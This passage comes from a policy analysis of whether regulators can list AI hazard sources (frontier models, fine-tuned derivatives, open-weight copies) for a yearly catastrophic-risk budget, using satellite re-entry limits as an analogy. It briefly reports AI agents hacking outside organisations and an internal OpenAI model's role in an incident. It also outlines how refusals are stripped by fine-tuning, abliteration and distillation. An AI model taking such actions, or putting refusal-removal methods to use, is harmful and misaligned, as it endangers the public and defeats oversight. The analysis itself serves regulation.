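At that limit, 1,000 re-entries a year would cause 0.1 expected casualties, and 10,000 would cause one. In *The risk on the ground and in the airspace*, Pardini and Anselmo use a standard formula for the chance of at least one casualty in a year, 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of casualties. For 0.1 expected casualties, the chance is about 9.5%. The chance that debris hits someone could therefore rise from year to year as re-entries increase, even if every satellite operator complies with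 the limit.

Something like this has begun to happen, though the risk has grown more slowly than the number of re-entries. Pardini and Anselmo found that uncontrolled re-entries became seven times as common between 2019 and 2024, while the chance of a casualty on the ground rose by a factor of three to four. The average risk of each re-entry therefore fell by about half, partly because of the increase in small satellites. They estimate a 5% to 10% chance of at least one casualty in 2024, and consider their results accurate to within a factor of two or three.

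The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to the US Congress, projects a much larger rise, to 0.6 casualties a year by 2035, or roughly one person injured or killed every two years. The projection assumes that twelve large satellite networks will be fully in operation and that debris from Starlink satellites survives re-entry. Starlink accounts for over 85% of the projected risk. Without it, the figure would be at most about 0.09 a year, not far above the FAA's estimate of 0.07 for 2021.

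In an October 2023 letter that CNN obtained and ABC 17 News reported, SpaceX rejected the projection and called the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate". AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public at Risk From Starlink Debris* reports that the company insisted its satellites burn up completely, and adds that 358 of them had come down without any report of debris on the ground. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing survived, since most of the Earth is ocean and people could easily miss small fragments on land.

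In August 2024 someone found a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium on a farm in Canada. Starlink traced it to one of its satellites and acknowledged that the standard NASA and European Space Agency software had predicted that the part would burn up. The satellite had come down after a failed launch, without the tumbling that normally helps break satellites apart, and Starlink has since corrected its calculations. It now estimates that about 5% of the mass of one recent model could survive, mostly as tiny pieces of solar cell that land too gently to hurt anyone. It puts the casualty risk from its latest version, which it can steer towards open ocean, below 1 in 100 million per satellite.

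If that estimate is right, 10,000 of these satellites could re-enter every year and cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties, although the rule would permit one. Even if the estimate were 1,000 times too low, the figure would be only 0.1. Technical improvement can therefore more than offset growth in numbers, and the permitted total can be a poor forecast of the actual one. But this safety would come from the company's design choices and depend on the accuracy of its models, since the limit would still allow another operator to launch satellites 10,000 times as dangerous.

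The FAA considered how a yearly limit, which it called a "risk budget", would work. It asked whether to allocate the budget in order of application or divide it equally among operators, which would require them all to apply at the start of the year. It also asked whether to count a satellite's risk in the year of launch or in the year it is expected to fall, which can be very uncertain. It noted that operators of large networks generally prefer limits on each satellite, while other commenters generally prefer limits on the total. The FAA also could not control every source, because it has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries. A national AI regulator would have the same difficulty with models trained or run abroad.

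### When a new source adds no new risk

The growth formula assumes that each new source can add its full share of risk, which is sometimes false. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to start a pandemic with an AI system's help, and that each needs only one copy of a capable model. Once they have access to one copy, a second identical copy gives them no further help. If each person has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding, the yearly risk is about 1 in 10,000 whether there is one copy or 165.

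A new source can lower the total risk if it displaces a more dangerous one. For instance, if a hospital switched from a poorly protected AI product to a new, well-protected one, the risk would fall even though the regulator had another source to list.

In such cases the shares overstate the danger. A regulator that assessed each of the 165 copies as if it were the only one would count the same 100 people 165 times. The budget would still be safe, but it would exclude copies that do no additional harm. Assessing each copy only by its marginal risk would be worse, because each of the 165 would be assigned zero and the original risk would be missing from every share.

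The objection holds only if misuse is limited by the number of would-be misusers rather than the number of models. The people who might misuse the new source must already have access to the old one, and the new source must not be more capable, cheaper to use or less well protected than the old one. A derivative model that lacks its parent's refusals is a new source of risk even if it is otherwise identical.

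Accident risk, by contrast, grows with the number of deployments, since each has its own operators, tools and opportunities for error. Suppose misuse creates a risk of 5 in 100,000 a year however many deployments there are, and each deployment adds a 1 in a million chance a year of a catastrophic accident. With 30 deployments, the total is 8 in 100,000, within a budget of 10 in 100,000. The total reaches the budget at 50 deployments. At 165 it is 21.5 in 100,000, more than double the budget, even though the risk from misuse, which takes up half the budget, has stayed the same.

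An exact duplicate can also add risk later. If a developer discovers in June that Heron is dangerous and switches off its own copy, a second copy on a stranger's computer prolongs the danger for the rest of the year, even though it added none while the developer's copy was available.

The FCC's view that interference from several satellite systems will not simply multiply is related to this objection. Two systems that share a frequency also interfere with each other, so their operators have to take measures to share it, and the FCC expects the same measures to protect geostationary services. Most AI deployments do not interfere with each other in this way, so their operators have no comparable incentive to limit the risk they add. The FCC could also leave supporters of an aggregate limit to prove that one was needed. In a budget meant to guarantee a limit on total risk, whoever claims that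 a new source is harmless should have to prove it, because the guarantee fails if the claim is wrong.

Fixed shares would need a lot of duplication to work in the example of growth from 30 to 165 models. If the first 30 use only half the budget, the other 135 can add at most 5 in 100,000 between them, or about 11% of a full share each. If each new model appears to use its full share when assessed alone, anyone relying on duplication would have to show that about 89% of that risk already existed. If the first 30 use the whole budget, they would have to show that all of it did.

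For misuse, such a case could start with tests of the old and new models on the same dangerous tasks, with their real safeguards in place. It would also need records of who can use each model, and evidence that attempts at misuse did not increase after the new model was released. To show that the new model had displaced the old one, a developer would need records that users had left the old model, and would have to shut it down so that misusers could not keep using it. Nobody can provide most of this evidence for an open-weight model, because its copies run on computers the developer cannot monitor.

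## Whether frontier models can be listed

Frontier models should be the easiest hazard sources to list, because few organisations can afford to make them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run large enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules costs tens of millions of euros. The research organisation Epoch AI had found 33 models trained at that scale by mid-2025. Only twelve developers had made them, and 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

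These developers also know in advance what they are about to make, because they have to reserve the computers beforehand. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the size of a large training run before it starts. Many then keep the weights in data centres they own or rent and let customers use the model over the internet, so they know which models are running and can switch one off. To find these models, a regulator would have to question a few dozen companies, which is much easier than searching the world's home computers.

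### Turning "frontier" into a test

A list of frontier models needs a rule for which models belong on it, but "frontier" has no precise boundary. Martino Lena (2026) observed in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the term's meaning still depends partly on criteria that developers choose for themselves.

A compute threshold replaces this judgement with a number. It covers every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that any general-purpose model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced ones, and classifies it as posing "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ FLOP in an export rule that the next administration abandoned.

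Someone who knows the details of a training run can calculate its compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The other, a common rule of thumb, is to multiply the number of learned values in the model by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion learned values, on about 15.6 trillion fragments. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

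Many developers publish neither kind of detail, so Epoch AI estimates their models' compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then reads the undisclosed model's compute off each curve and takes the median. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of average size could put the true figure at about 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

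The method doesn't suit reasoning models, which score higher partly because they compute for longer before answering. For these and for video generators, Epoch AI looks at how good the model is and how much hardware the developer has. It rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. It also names 22 models that it can't rule out, though they are probably below the threshold. A list could therefore have anywhere from nine to 55 models, depending on how much evidence it requires to include one.

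### Counts and forecasts

In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's data to count about 30 released models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 and 81 respectively, with wide ranges around both.

Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They got this figure by averaging the past growth in training spending, 6.3 times a year, with the 3.4 suggested by a detailed analysis of chip supply and investment, giving the analysis three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, models within a factor of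 ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute.

The result depends heavily on how much of the training compute goes to the largest model. If that model takes half, at most two developers can train models of that size, while as many as twenty could if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier in the coming years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the largest training run from the cost of the computers, their performance for the price and how long the run lasts. It then projects how many notable models developers will release each year and how many of them will be close to the largest. Epoch AI gives a median projection, a conservative scenario in which investment stalls and an aggressive one in which it booms.

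| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures mark a 90% interval, whereas Epoch AI's come from two alternative scenarios. The two forecasts are closer than they look in the table. If the number of models grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's middle figures, it would reach roughly 110 by the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their interval.

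It is too early to tell which forecast is better, because Epoch AI's list of 33 models dates from only a few months after Kumar and Manning's count. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median implies an average of about 37 new models a year, so "tens" within months would match or exceed their forecast. But "tens" is too vague to show which forecast is better, and it has no bearing on the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

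If a regulator used these forecasts to divide its risk budget among 165 models and 306 appeared, fixed shares would permit 1.85 times the intended risk. Kumar and Manning's plausible range includes 306 models.

Both forecasts probably also undercount models, because they rely on a database of notable ones, meaning those that are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train or otherwise important. This matters little near the frontier, where almost any released model is notable, but it matters a lot at lower levels of training compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them met its criteria for notability.

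### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, partly because training gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning used an analysis of chip supply that assumes chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If costs fell at the same pace, a training run that costs €30 million today would cost less than €7 million in three years, and many more organisations could afford one.

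A relative threshold avoids this by moving with the frontier. For example, it could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Because the number hardly grows, the rule seems well suited to a regulator that has to fix shares of the risk budget in advance.

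However, the number is stable only because models leave the list as new ones join. If the largest training run grows 4.6 times larger each year, as in Epoch AI's median projection, a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the new record after about 18 months. At 15 new models a year, developers would release about 60 from 2025 through 2028, but at most 22 or 23 would still be on the list at the end. The others might still be in use at hospitals and chemical companies.

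A model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't lose that ability when a rival trains a bigger one. It may become less dangerous in practice if people move to newer models or if defences improve, for example when software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. But a regulator would have to check that this had happened, and a growing gap in training compute is poor evidence that it has.

A better rule would use the relative threshold only to decide which models join the list, and keep each model there until nobody runs it any more. The list would then grow by about 15 models a year, more slowly than under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would still grow without limit unless developers retired old models. A single company can decide to retire a hosted model. The regulator would also need to know the size of the world's largest training run, which the developer might not have disclosed.

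### What official lists achieve

The EU has gone furthest towards an official list. Once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the model loses its classification. A dangerous model normally keeps its classification even if it has good safeguards. This is appropriate for a risk budget, because safeguards can fail.

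Article 52 of the AI Act, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces online, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It isn't clear that the Commission has done so. The European Commission's July 30 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), announces a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but mentions no list of models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. The list may exist, but outsiders can't tell from these sources which models would be on it.

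The Commission almost certainly knows more than it has published. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the office must have formed at least a provisional view of which developers those were. The requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but the Commission did not publish all the names.

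A private list could still support a risk budget if it were accurate, and the Commission can compile a more accurate one than Epoch AI because developers have to report to it. However, developers choose how to calculate their compute, and in March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official who said that the larger ones were hesitant to share information. The AI Office could not compel them to until August, when it gained the power to demand documents and run its own tests. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who might know of models that their employers have not reported.

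Elsewhere, official lists are less suited to the purpose. California and Illinois have laws that put duties on frontier model developers, but they do not set up a list like the EU's. Huxiu explains that California adds the compute from retraining to a model's total, and that the Illinois law also covers development. In both states, however, the main disclosures are due when a developer deploys a model, so a list compiled from them would omit models that had not yet been deployed.

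China's internet regulator publishes lists of generative AI services that have registered under rules from 2023. The rules cover services offered to the public, so a company does not have to register a model it uses only internally. The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of models, because several registered services can run on the same model.

### Models inside the laboratory

The most serious omission is probably models that developers have not released. Kumar and Manning forecast only released models, and Epoch AI includes only publicly known ones. Unreleased models can already do damage, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

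Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the developer's duties depend on a release that may never happen. Andrš replies that a company can't assume a model is exempt merely because it stays in-house. The European Commission partly supports her, since it treats internal use as equivalent to putting a model on the market, at least when the model is essential to a product or service that others use in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there.

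On this reading, a model that runs part of a commercial product behind the scenes would count, but one that exists only for an experiment might not. The experimental model is the harder case for a risk budget, because its developer may be testing it with fewer safeguards than any product would have. The EU may soon settle whether such a model counts. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

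The regulator at least knows which companies to ask. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could find models that no document mentions, but they would have to keep looking, because a developer can produce new experimental versions much faster than it releases products.

### One model with many versions

A developer may release a model in January, train it further and release it again in June under a new name. The European Commission counts the two releases as one model if the same developer made them from the same large initial training run. It chose this rule because it could not find a good way to decide which changes make a new model. Epoch AI has a similar rule and counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

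The rule prevents double counting, but applying it takes information that perhaps only the developer has. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have their own entries on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. If that model was GPT-4o, one training run appears on the list three times.

The opposite problem is that a single entry can hide a large change. Further training can make a model much better at finding software flaws, so the June version might need a larger share of the risk budget than the January version received. The list would still look the same under the EU's rule. The rule also affects when the AI Act applies. Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply, and the Commission accepts that a new release of such a model may still qualify for the delay.

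A risk budget could keep one entry per training run and require a new assessment whenever the developer changes the model substantially. The FAA treats changes to a certified aeroplane in a similar way, but AI developers change their models far more often.

### Capable models below the threshold

Compute measures what went into a model, and models with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP. A distilled model could also stay below the threshold. If a company trained one on Heron's answers and kept those answers private, the Commission would count the compute used to produce them, but not the much larger amount used to train Heron.

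The Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the developer of such a model does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission must first find the model. More detailed criteria for systemic risk might help, but according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission put off work on them in an internal note and gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold.

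Changing the threshold would trade one problem for another. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the expected list for the end of 2028 from 165 models to 81, based on Kumar and Manning's medians, but the models dropped from the list could still cause harm. Lowering it to 10²³ would include more of the small but capable models, but also hundreds of others from developers that are harder to find.

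### How close frontier models come to a closed list

Of the four requirements for a closed list, frontier models best meet the requirement that the regulator can hold someone to each entry's share of the risk budget. The AI Act places its duties on the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reports. A developer can fully carry out such an order if the model is hosted, but if it has published the weights, it can only stop distributing more copies.

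The regulator can also meet the requirement to count each source only once by listing one entry per training run, provided it can see training records instead of relying on product names.

Keeping the list valid for a whole budget period is harder. Kumar and Manning's median implies that a new model passes 10²⁵ FLOP about every ten days on average, so a list from January would lack about 37 models by the end of December. Early notification helps, because a regulator that learns of a training run before it ends can set aside a share of the budget for the resulting model. National lists also miss risks from abroad. EU rules do not cover a model that its developer offers only in China, but a pandemic that started with its help would still spread to the EU.

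Frontier models do not meet the requirement that every source be listed. The AI Act doesn't ensure a complete list either, because developers must notify the Commission of a model but don't need approval before running it. A determined regulator could probably name nearly all the large models on its own market. Those it missed would mostly be inside companies it already supervises, so they would be easier to find than a copy altered by someone it doesn't know. But a single missed model could take the total risk over the budget.

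## Whether fine-tuned derivatives and open-weight copies can be listed

Once a frontier developer publishes a model's weights, anyone else can copy or fine-tune the model. Doing so requires neither a data centre nor anyone's permission, so questioning a few dozen companies would not reveal the resulting sources of risk.

### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning takes little data. A few thousand worked examples can make a model better at legal drafting or chemistry. Removing refusals can be just as easy, because developers usually teach a model to refuse in a fairly short stage near the end of training, and another short stage can reverse that.

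An adapter can do much the same for less money. Its maker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, which users load together with the original. Because an adapter does nothing by itself, a regulator would have to decide whether to list adapters or every combination of an adapter and a model.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The smaller model usually loses a little accuracy and keeps most of its refusals, and many more people can run it. In late October 2026, the *Models* catalogue on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, showed about 117,000 recent downloads for a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 1.38 million for a quantized version from another group.

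Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training. The results are hard to predict. A merge of two models might have one's skill in biology and the other's lack of refusals, or it might be worse than both.

Some people remove a model's refusals without retraining it, a method they call abliteration. They find the pattern of internal activity that appears when the model refuses, then edit the weights to suppress it. The catalogue already included an abliterated version of the new DeepSeek model, updated ten days after DeepSeek last updated the original.

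Distillation requires only a model's answers, so people can distill a hosted model without having its weights. The new model acquires some of the skills shown in the answers, but it may not refuse dangerous requests unless its maker included refusals in the training examples.

A regulator can't tell how dangerous a derivative is just from how it was made. Fine-tuning can add or remove refusals, and quantizing a model may be harmless or may let thousands more people run a dangerous model.

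A copy keeps the original's abilities and built-in refusals but lacks the protections the developer runs around the model, such as filters that check each request, records of what customers ask and the ability to close accounts. Heron could therefore be too dangerous on a stranger's computer even if it is safe enough in its developer's data centre.

### Family trees of declared parents

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can add tags that name its parent and state how they changed it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to map the 1.86 million models then on the site, linking each declared parent to its children to form family trees.

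One family tree of models starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from Granite, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, and most of the tree descends from one of those two. A regulator who checked only the models made directly from Granite would have seen 18 of its 146 derivatives. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

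The trees rely on tags, so Laufer and colleagues could not include a relationship that nobody had declared. They treated different sizes of the same company's model as unrelated unless a tag connected them. Merged models are harder to place in a tree because they have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues suggest that nearly all the families could join into one if merging became common.

About a third of the models had no model card, the document that is supposed to explain a model's function and risks. Models with declared relatives almost always had one, so most of the models without cards are also of unknown origin. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A regulator may learn from such a card which software made the model, but not whether the model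 still refuses to help with a pathogen.

Licences also change between a model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15% of them, usually because the child's was more permissive. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms. Yet when a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often one without Google's restrictions on use. A developer that tried to impose safety duties through its licence could expect many derivatives to lack them within a generation or two.

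### Counts that differ by a factor of two

Hugging Face has grown quickly since that study. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, an average of about 2,500 a day, according to a summary of the company's summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). By late October, the site's own counter showed 3,192,960.

凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September. A repository is a project page that can hold a model, a dataset or an application, so agents' share of new models could be higher or lower. Still, the number of sources may soon depend less on how many people have the time and skill to make them.

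The number of derivatives depends on the definition as well as the date. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, but over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. The narrower count had reached 151,448 in the summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August (Rai, 2026), but it may have counted models on other sites or used a looser definition. If a regulator divided the risk budget equally among Qwen derivatives, each share would be about twice as large under the summer count as under Alibaba's.

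The narrower count grew by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, a list of Qwen derivatives that was complete on January 1 would be missing 66,000 to 77,000 of them by the end of December.

### Why most entries do not matter, and how to find those that do

Nearly all of these models are irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and many others transcribe speech, sort documents or generate images in a particular style. Wallstreetcn reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads. A regulator could exclude most of the irrelevant models based on their function and small size, without testing them.

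Excluding unpopular models would be a mistake, because a person planning an attack needs only one download. Models with more than 100 billion weights, which include many of the most capable open-weight models, account for just 1% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. Leaving out the other 55%, each with fewer than 200 downloads, made sense for a business study. By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. The two counts probably measure downloads differently, because the proportion would be only about 71% even if every model added since the study had fewer than 200.

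A regulator could use family trees to narrow the search, starting with the descendants of models that tests show can help someone make a pathogen and leaving most others for later. But a derivative may have gained skills its parent lacked, or lost the parent's refusals, so the regulator would still have to test it for both. If screening by family tree left 1% of the models on Hugging Face, or 32,000, testing them at 100 a day would take about 320 days. In that time, people would upload another 800,000 models that needed screening.

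Testing each parent model in the worst form that someone could plausibly give it would be faster than inspecting every derivative. Evaluators would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous material and give it good tools, then treat the result as an upper limit on the danger of ordinary derivatives. The FAA similarly allows engineers to assume that any failure of a complicated unit will have the worst effect. The test would not show how many derivatives exist, and the limit could be too low if someone later found a better way to fine-tune the model.

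A model's label is a poor substitute for testing it. One of the most popular entries in the October catalogue is an "uncensored" image generator with 2.18 million recent downloads. Its lack of restrictions may cause serious harm, but it is unlikely to help anyone start a pandemic. An uncensored version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads. A regulator has more reason to test that one, but can't tell from the label how well the restrictions were removed or whether the original model contained dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to avoid attention could also remove the restrictions and leave "uncensored" out of the name.

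### Finding parents that nobody declared

A regulator with access to two models' weights can often tell whether one was derived from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights. The maker of a derivative can disguise the resemblance by rearranging parts of the model without changing its behaviour, so a good test has to allow for such rearrangement.

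If only the answers are available, as with hosted models, the regulator can ask both models the same questions and check whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. This is less conclusive because models that learned from the same websites give many of the same answers, and heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship.

Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms on a site with millions of models. Suppose 10,000 of the 3.19 million models on Hugging Face are undeclared derivatives of Heron, and a test detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of unrelated models. It would find 9,000 derivatives, miss 1,000 and wrongly flag about 31,800 other models. Only 22% of the flagged models would be derivatives of Heron. Most flags would be correct only if the test wrongly flagged less than about 0.28% of unrelated models.

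The tags describing a model also give some evidence of its ancestry, since Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family have more similar tags than models chosen at random. But two children of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, perhaps partly because people use the same software to create them. Similar tags could therefore mean that two models have a common ancestor or only that their makers used the same tool.

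Distilled models are the hardest to trace because they are trained on another model's answers but have their own weights. The full name of the uncensored Qwen model includes the word "Fable", which is also the name of a model from Anthropic. If its maker trained it on Claude Fable's answers, Claude Fable is in effect a second parent, whose weights Anthropic has never published. But the word might be an advertisement or a coincidence. Anthropic could search its records for customers who had collected large numbers of answers, and the maker could show what the training data contained. A regulator would need access to those records or the training data, since the published weights may not show whether the model was trained on Claude Fable's answers.

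Longpre and colleagues faced a milder version of the same problem. Because the tags on Hugging Face often lacked information, they paid trained annotators to look up how the most popular models were made. This gave them better data on 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. The work was practical because the list was short and popular models usually have documentation.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

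Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the "provider" of a new one and take on a developer's duties. Under the approximate test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of a fixed threshold. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

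Developers who modify a model may often need to use the fixed figure. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information about the hardware used to train them, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网).

Hardly any of the changes that take little compute come close to the limit. Someone who fine-tuned all of Llama 3.1's weights in the ordinary way would have to use about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used, to become the provider of a new model. Training it on 100 million tokens, which is probably more than enough to remove its refusals, would fall short by a factor of 52,000. Adapters usually need no more training than that. Quantization, merging and abliteration need little or none, and someone who only runs a copy has not modified the model.

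The test is a poor guide to which derivatives belong in a risk budget, because removing a safeguard can take far less computing than adding a skill. It does make sense for deciding who must produce safety documents, since a hospital that teaches a model its own abbreviations shouldn't have to produce the same ones as a frontier laboratory.

A test based on changes in behaviour might work better. One of the outside studies published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025 proposes a framework for classifying a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough. Such a rule could cover a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, however little the change cost. But somebody would have to test the model before and after the change, and people who remove safeguards for harmful purposes are the least likely to do this and report the result.

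### What downloads and scans can count

No public record lists who holds a copy of an open-weight model. Download figures are the closest substitute, but one download can lead to a thousand copies if a company installs the file on all its servers, or to none if the user deletes it the same day. People can also pass the weights to each other on a disk or host them on other websites, creating copies which download figures may miss.

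The figures also include many automated downloads. One widely used program for running language models downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses that model. To reduce such distortions, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, which gave 2.2 billion downloads for all of Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. In August 2026, Rai reported that Alibaba's models alone had passed 3 billion in six months. Growth may explain much of the difference, but the two totals aren't comparable because they treat repeated downloads differently, and neither measures how many copies exist.

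Repackaging also makes copies and derivatives harder to list. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups which convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of recent downloads. Someone who downloads Heron from such a group has, for practical purposes, a copy of Heron, but Heron's own page doesn't count the download. Anyone compiling the list has to find all the repackaged versions before adding up the copies, and has to decide whether a change of format makes a new derivative.

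Developers could require people to identify themselves before downloading. A regulator would then have the names of the first holders, if they told the truth, but wouldn't know whom they passed the weights to. Few developers do this, and in 2025, models that asked users to accept conditions and share information about themselves received 1.2% of the downloads in the sample that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail.

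Internet scans count machines that are running a model and will respond to requests from strangers. Their great advantage over download counts is that they detect real installations. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, can accept requests from other machines. If the owner leaves it open to the internet, researchers can find it by sending a harmless request to one address after another, and can then request a list of its installed models.

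An internet scan finds only copies that their owners have left reachable from the internet. It misses copies behind an ordinary home router or a company firewall, and those on computers without an internet connection. Researchers may also count a machine twice if its address changes between scans, or count a decoy that a security company has set up to attract attackers. Owners can also rename an installed model, so the name a scan finds may be wrong. Once someone removes the duplicates and decoys, scans can help establish a minimum number of running copies, but not a maximum. They are especially likely to miss a dangerous model that someone is hiding.

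### Private copies, stolen copies and recalls

Many derivatives never appear on a public site. A bank might fine-tune a downloaded model on its customers' letters and keep the result on its own servers because the law and caution discourage publishing it. Such a model is probably harmless, and the bank would answer a regulator who asked, but the regulator would first have to know to ask that bank. A criminal group with a private derivative would not answer truthfully.

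Theft can also create unlisted copies of a hosted model. An intruder or a disloyal employee who copies Heron's weights has good reason to hide it, and the developer may not notice for months. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory of Heron's official copies would look the same after the theft as before.

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its developer cannot recall the copies or their fine-tuned derivatives as a carmaker recalls cars. Carmakers can trace most owners through registration records, and most owners want the defect fixed. No one has such records for downloaded weights, and the holders who most want a dangerous ability have the least reason to give it up. Even if the developer publishes a safer version, these holders can keep using the old one. Hugging Face can remove a model's page, but that only stops new downloads from its own site. Removal also makes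 the record less complete, because Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they gathered their data. A model withdrawn as dangerous before then would be missing from their figures while its copies remained in use.

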